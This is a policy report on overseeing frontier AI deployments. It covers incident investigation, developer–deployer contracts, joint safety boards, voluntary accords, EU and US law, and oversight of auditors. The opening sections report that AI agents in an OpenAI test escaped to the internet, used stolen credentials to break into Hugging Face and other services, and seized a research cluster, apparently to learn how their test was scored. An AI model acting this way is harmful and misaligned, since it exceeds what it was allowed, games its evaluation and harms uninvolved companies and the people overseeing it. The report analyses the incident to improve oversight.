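On 28 July, OpenAI reported that during the same incident its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. It was still notifying the services' owners as its review continued. Those owners were even less likely than Hugging Face to work out what had happened, because someone using valid credentials may look like an ordinary customer.

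### What OpenAI reports having changed

OpenAI reports stronger barriers between its test environments and the internet, as well as several changes to how staff find and handle problems:

- Monitoring of written reasoning is now mandatory for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
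- New rules will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond.
- OpenAI will specify who can stop a test, who can approve restarting it and who coordinates notices to affected parties.

The 30-minute rule most directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to continue. But the rule depends on the monitoring to rate the alert as severe, and OpenAI was still developing the severity levels and the tools for stopping tests across the company when it published its report.

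Most of these changes are internal. OpenAI plans to decide who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". But its plan includes no dedicated way for outsiders to ask whether OpenAI's agents are attacking them, so a company in Hugging Face's position would still have to guess whom to contact.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI faced pressure to explain itself before it had agreed to an outside investigation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July the company promised a technical report but did not say when it would publish it. A day later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to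 provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, about:

- which models took part
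- what instructions the models had
- what the models did
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed, a question OpenAI asked them to add

At first, the investigators worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators substantially revised their findings as a result. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

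Outsiders with access to the agents' reasoning concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. This corrected the first statement from the developer, OpenAI, and Hugging Face's timeline, which had both described an attempt to steal the answers.

The investigators could not query the main model or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure data directly, though OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use the model either. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, and other agents running on the same model had joined the attack. METR noticed no cases of the model lying but could not rule it out.

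### The dispute over the terms

There is a strong case that these terms prevented a real inquiry. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, supplied the evidence and had broad rights to redact the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives a longer official period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. Both periods excluded the signs in late May.

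The excluded subjects limited the investigation even more than the dates did. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. They therefore could not judge why staff let the test continue on 27 June, even though that day fell within the official period. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but it did so as one of the experts assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

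In its defence, METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared far more than it had first planned. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

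METR also discloses that it needs good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its decisions during drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. These incentives are a good reason to read the report as evidence about the agents rather than about OpenAI's conduct. The report doesn't criticize OpenAI's response, but that means little because the terms of the investigation excluded the subject.

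METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent". That is fair for the access to unredacted reasoning and the decision to involve outsiders while the company was still investigating, but the narrow scope would be a poor precedent. In an earlier post, METR had proposed also examining whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those proposals concern the models, so a full inquiry would also have to cover the decisions of the people running the tests.

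### What agreements made in advance would have changed

The measure most likely to have prevented the attack is a written trigger, a rule set beforehand that if an agent reached the internet in a test that forbade it, OpenAI would stop every test in the same environment. That rule would have applied in late May. But stopping is not enough, because OpenAI did stop in early July, then repaired what it had found and restarted within two days. The trigger also needed a condition for restarting, such as approval from someone outside the testing team who had read the earlier alerts and knew what the agents had done.

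Even a careful restart might have failed, because after OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another flaw that nobody had known about. A better trigger would have given OpenAI more chances to notice the danger, but it could not have guaranteed a secure test environment.

A contact route would have shortened the confusion. Suppose that on 13 July Hugging Face had sent the server names and stolen credentials in its logs to a security contact at each large AI developer, and that each developer had promised to check them against its test records within a day. The companies might then have found the match on 14 July instead of 20 July. The attack on Hugging Face would already have happened, but OpenAI could have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents gained full control of one of its own research clusters.

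Such a route has to be open to companies that are not AI developers. OpenAI was part of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, but Hugging Face was not. The rules must also require the recipient to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts, since searching only the accounts would have missed this attack. The route would not have helped against an attacker running a downloaded model, because no developer would have had the records.

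An investigation contract signed before the incident could have let outside investigators start on 21 July instead of 29 July. More importantly, it could have fixed the scope before OpenAI knew which questions would be embarrassing. It should have covered the earliest related signs, given investigators the right to interview the staff who made each decision, and limited redactions to defined categories such as passwords and unrepaired flaws. It could also have given Hugging Face the right to add questions, since Hugging Face had suffered the harm and held half of the evidence.

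The contract would not have prevented the breach or made the evidence much easier to read. Many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and three people could not have read 1,300 records in six days. The contract could have required OpenAI to run the investigators' questions on the model under supervision, but it should not have forced OpenAI to give outsiders unrestricted use of a model that had just attacked another company.

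## Choosing who decides and who can compel the others

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI alone decided whether to stop its tests, which records to hand over and what the outside investigators could examine. The hospital group would have just as little say over its own suppliers unless it secured some in advance through a contract, a joint board, an industry body or a public authority. These arrangements differ most in what happens when a party refuses to comply.

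| Arrangement | Who may stop a release | Who must hand over information | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Each party, for the part it controls | Whoever promised to, and only to the other party | Damages, termination, or a consequence written into the contract |
| Joint board | The board, if its members have agreed to wait for its approval | The members | The companies' leaders settle it, unless the members agreed on a penalty |
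| Industry body | Normally nobody | Nobody, if sharing is voluntary | Criticism, or loss of membership |
| Public authority | The authority or a court, where the law allows it | The companies that the law covers | Fines, court orders or withdrawal of the model |

### What a contract can compel

A contract can cover details that no law mentions, such as the host's filter rules, and it takes effect as soon as the parties sign it. But a hospital group that sues over a missing change notice may wait years for a judgment, and it has to prove that the missing notice caused a loss. Patients and other affected third parties usually cannot enforce the contract.

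The parties can avoid much of this delay by agreeing on consequences that take effect without a court. For example, if the developer doesn't send its test results for a new version within five days of a request, the contract could treat the developer's guarantee about medicine lists as lapsed and let the host keep the old version running for the hospital group. The developer could still refuse to send the results, but it would have to pay for nurses to answer the affected questions.

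The parties must also decide who can stop the service. A sensible rule would let any party pause the part it controls, but require agreement from everyone whose assessment depends on that part before it restarts. This rule will sometimes interrupt a safe service, and a host that sells a rival model could misuse it. To limit both problems, the party that pauses should give written reasons within a day, and the pause should end after a week unless that party supplies evidence.

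Small deployers may not get such terms, because developers offer most customers a standard contract. Several hospital groups could negotiate together or ask the host to negotiate for them. A host has more influence because it can decline to offer a model, as Microsoft could have done after testing Grok 4. Even with a good contract, a deployer can stop only its own use of the model, not use by the developer's other customers.

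### The Deployment Safety Board

Members of a joint board can agree that none of them will release a model until the board approves it. The best-known example in frontier AI is the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review OpenAI's models.

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the review process in 2021. They defined capability thresholds together, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. For each review, staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including the results of simulated attacks and sometimes outside evaluations. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, since it could add safeguards at that stage and measure their effect.

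This is a good division of work, with a joint review of the model followed by a separate review of the product. But Microsoft does not say in its description what would happen if the board refused approval or if one company went ahead without it.

Microsoft reportedly went ahead without it in 2022, testing GPT-4 on Bing users in India months before the model's public release. The allegation became public in 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said some staff believed Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. A Microsoft spokesman denied this, telling The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4.

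Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a fuller account in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft ran it without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, recalled that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. OpenAI does not seem to have published an account.

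Microsoft has confirmed which model it used. The evidence that the board had not cleared the test comes from insiders, but a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey makes the same claim. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the book, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. The insiders' account and the book may share some sources, so they may not be fully independent.

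Hagey also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes similar evidence from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review, which Murati did not believe. That board may have been the joint one.

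Microsoft could bypass the board because it controlled Bing and needed nobody's help to start the test. A host can prevent this by having its software block users' requests to a model version until both companies have approved it. The rule has to cover small trials too, or a company could call almost any early release a test. To prevent misreporting, the joint board should send its decisions directly to each company's directors. An auditor can then compare those decisions with the host's records of which models answered real users.

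Both members of such a board earn money from a release, so the board should also have an outside voting member. It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists, and Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve. A deployer that gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft should ask who reviews them now and whether that reviewer can stop a release.

### Industry bodies and the White House accord

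An industry body can include more companies than a joint board, but it usually has less power over each of them. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, cannot block a release, and its members decide what to share.

An industry body can be powerful if other institutions support it. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects and grades their plants, and the operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A federal regulator can also close a plant. American AI developers have no comparable insurer or regulator, so a bad review from their own industry body would have much weaker consequences for them.

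The most prominent recent attempt at self-regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US government's new term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. They committed themselves to four layers of control:

- monitoring their models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an external auditor or evaluator
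- an independent board committee that oversees the controls

President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements (Infosecurity Magazine). It also establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon, which both host other developers' models, attended the event but did not sign, so many deployers will rely on a host that has not made the accord's promises.

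The accord had no deadlines until its signatories agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

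Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that all of these deadlines are voluntary and that none requires the auditors to finish by a certain date. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it no access until summer and still meet the deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic had already arranged outside assessments in the autumn, so they may not need to hire anyone new. Deployers should ask each signatory what its auditor will examine, when the work will start and when the results will appear.

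### What the law requires companies to tell each other

The EU's AI Act gives firms that build on a general-purpose model a legal right to information from its developer. Since August 2025, developers have had to give these firms documentation that explains what the model can and cannot do, though developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027. The Act's minimum list for this documentation includes items such as acceptable uses, input formats and the origin of training data, but not test results. Developers may also protect their trade secrets.

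The Code of Practice helps fill this gap. Developers that sign its transparency chapter agree to respond, normally within 14 days, when a firm requests further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. If the hospital group were in Europe, it could ask how accuracy changes as the list of medicines gets longer. It would qualify because the Act treats an organisation that builds an AI system for its own use as the system's "provider" as well as its deployer.

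Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Code, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Even a one-day limit would not have made OpenAI report earlier in the Hugging Face case, because it did not know that its models were responsible.

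The Act's rules for high-risk systems will also require deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell its provider immediately about a serious incident. The provider will normally have 15 days to report the incident to a national authority, or 10 if someone has died. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

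In the United States, state laws impose the main duties, which apply to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this law.

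Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives deployers a way to make some voluntary promises enforceable. If a developer writes its accord commitments into its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty when the developer breaks them.

California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent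 audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

| Law | Developer's duties | Deployer's duties | What neither must tell the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Document the model for firms that build on it; if it has systemic risk, report serious incidents to the AI Office | None under these rules | The developer's incident reports; failures that the deployer finds |
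| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Supply the information and help agreed in writing with the system's provider | Monitor the system; suspend it if it presents a risk; report serious incidents to its provider and the authorities | Near misses |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish model reports and, if large, a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | None | Incidents; planned changes |
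| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | If large, publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None | Incidents; planned changes |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties if large, with annual independent audits from 2028 | None | Incidents; planned changes |

Contracts are most useful for the items in the last column. If the developer reports an incident to California, it doesn't have to tell the hospital group. The state laws don't require the hospital group to tell the developer about a dangerous reply. Those laws also place no duties on a company merely for hosting someone else's model, so only a contract would make the host announce a new filter rule. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a deployer's report goes to the provider of the system. If the provider isn't the model's developer, their written agreement should require the provider to pass the report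 on to the developer.

The state laws may also change. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, describes an order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to propose a national law that would override many of them. A contract should therefore state each deadline in full instead of referring to a state law, so that the duty still applies if the law is struck down or overridden.

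### Which authorities can stop a release

The AI Office has had the clearest legal power to stop a model since 2 August 2026, when the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework.

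Firms that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if they believe its developer has broken the Act. This could help a hospital group that cannot afford a lawsuit. But the AI Office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so nobody knows how quickly it would act on a complaint or how willing it would be to withdraw a popular model.

California cannot block a release under SB 53, but courts can sometimes order a company to stop. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to freeze the development of the most advanced models at five companies. They sued under the state's unfair competition law and quoted warnings about catastrophic harm from the companies' executives. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no court had ruled on the claims. On 16 November, California's attorney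 general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure", as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents, but they will rarely move fast enough to stop a release that is a week away.

The US government acted much faster in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare describes the case in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A hospital that relied on either model would have needed enough nurses, or a second model it had already tested, to manage without it for those 19 days.

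Federal officials also test models before release. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary framework for vetting models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would learn the details. According to Fortune (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

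Publishing some tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, but keeping those tests secret seriously disadvantages deployers. A hospital group cannot find out which tests its model went through or what the results were, so it should not treat a model's release as evidence that the government considers it safe.

### A body to oversee the auditors

If developers have to hire auditors, somebody needs to check the auditors' work. A deployer cannot easily judge an audit when the evidence is confidential, and the developer has little reason to complain about a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues require accredited auditors at their second assurance level and above, so someone would have to be chosen to accredit them.

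One proposal is to create a public body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress established in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Firms that audit American public companies have to register with the PCAOB. It sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

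A similar body for AI could register auditors and check them for conflicts of interest. Its inspectors could read the unredacted evidence behind a sample of reports and judge whether it supported the conclusions. This would help with the disputes over redaction, because a hospital group could rely on an inspector who had seen the redacted evidence. Deployers and employees could also send the body complaints about an audit.

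Experience in accounting suggests that inspecting auditors is worthwhile. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors often choose risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Still, AI auditors have much less detailed standards and much less experience than accountants do.

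There are few AI auditors and no settled standards. Strict entry rules could leave the work to large consultancies that can handle the paperwork, some of which also sell other services to developers. The oversight body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers. It could start by registering auditors, publishing their conflicts of interest and reviewing a few audits a year, then license auditors once there are standards to test them against.

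Politicians in Washington have proposed several forms of oversight. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill from June 2026, includes a part on independent verification. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill, would set up federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and its full title includes "Independent Evaluation". Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

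### Mandatory or voluntary

The strongest reason to make assessment mandatory is that the companies with the worst results have the most to gain from refusing. If audits are voluntary, a careful developer may also lose customers to a rival that saves time by skipping them, whereas a legal duty delays both. Companies can stay out of a voluntary scheme, as Microsoft and Amazon did with the accord, or weaken their promises later, as xAI did with its safety framework.

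Voluntary schemes can start sooner than mandatory ones. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois's mandatory audits are more than a year away. Companies can also change a voluntary test as soon as a better one appears. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

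SB 53 is an attempt to deal with this dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". They consider the law only a first step, and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The information matters because a state that learns only about catastrophes will have little evidence for improving its rules.

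A published law with a revenue threshold may treat small developers better than the secret federal framework. Smaller developers worry that the framework will favour large companies, and Fortune reports that officials discussed it with only a handful of companies in the room. Although the framework is voluntary, small companies could still face rules that their larger rivals helped to shape. Cost is also a weak objection to such a law for companies above the threshold. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs at most $600,000, which is about 0.12% of $500 million in revenue.

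A better objection is that employees may write down less if they expect a regulator to read it. This is a good reason to protect people who report near misses, as US aviation does, but companies should still have to report serious harm. The case for compulsion is strong for incident reports, auditors' access and warnings to deployers about known limits. It is much weaker for particular tests, because a test that works well this year may be useless once developers have trained their models on similar questions.

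### When the hospital group and the developer disagree

Suppose the developer releases a new version and plans to retire the old one in 30 days. The hospital group's tests find 19 harmful replies in 2,000, compared with 5 for the old version. The developer found no such problem in its own tests and refuses to delay. The hospital group cannot stop the release, but its contract sets out how to escalate the disagreement.

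| Time | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The hospital group's safety lead | Refuse the new version for questions about medicines, and send them to nurses if the old one is unavailable |
| Within 2 days | A named executive at the developer and another at the host | Keep the old version running for the hospital group for another 60 days |
| Within 10 days | An expert whom the parties chose when they signed the contract | Decide whether the new version breaks the developer's guarantee |
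| Within 15 days | The hospital group's board | Accept a restricted use or end the contract without a penalty |

The safety lead needs the power to act without approval from the website team or the finance director, who may worry more about the cost of extra nurses. The expert should not be the developer's regular auditor, who may have approved the new version. If the developer withholds evidence, the expert should assume that the evidence would have supported the hospital group.

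The executives keep the old version running, and the expert finds that the new one breaks the guarantee. The hospital group's patients are now safer, but other hospitals may already be using the new version. The contract should therefore allow the hospital group to send its findings to regulators and other deployers, even if the developer objects.
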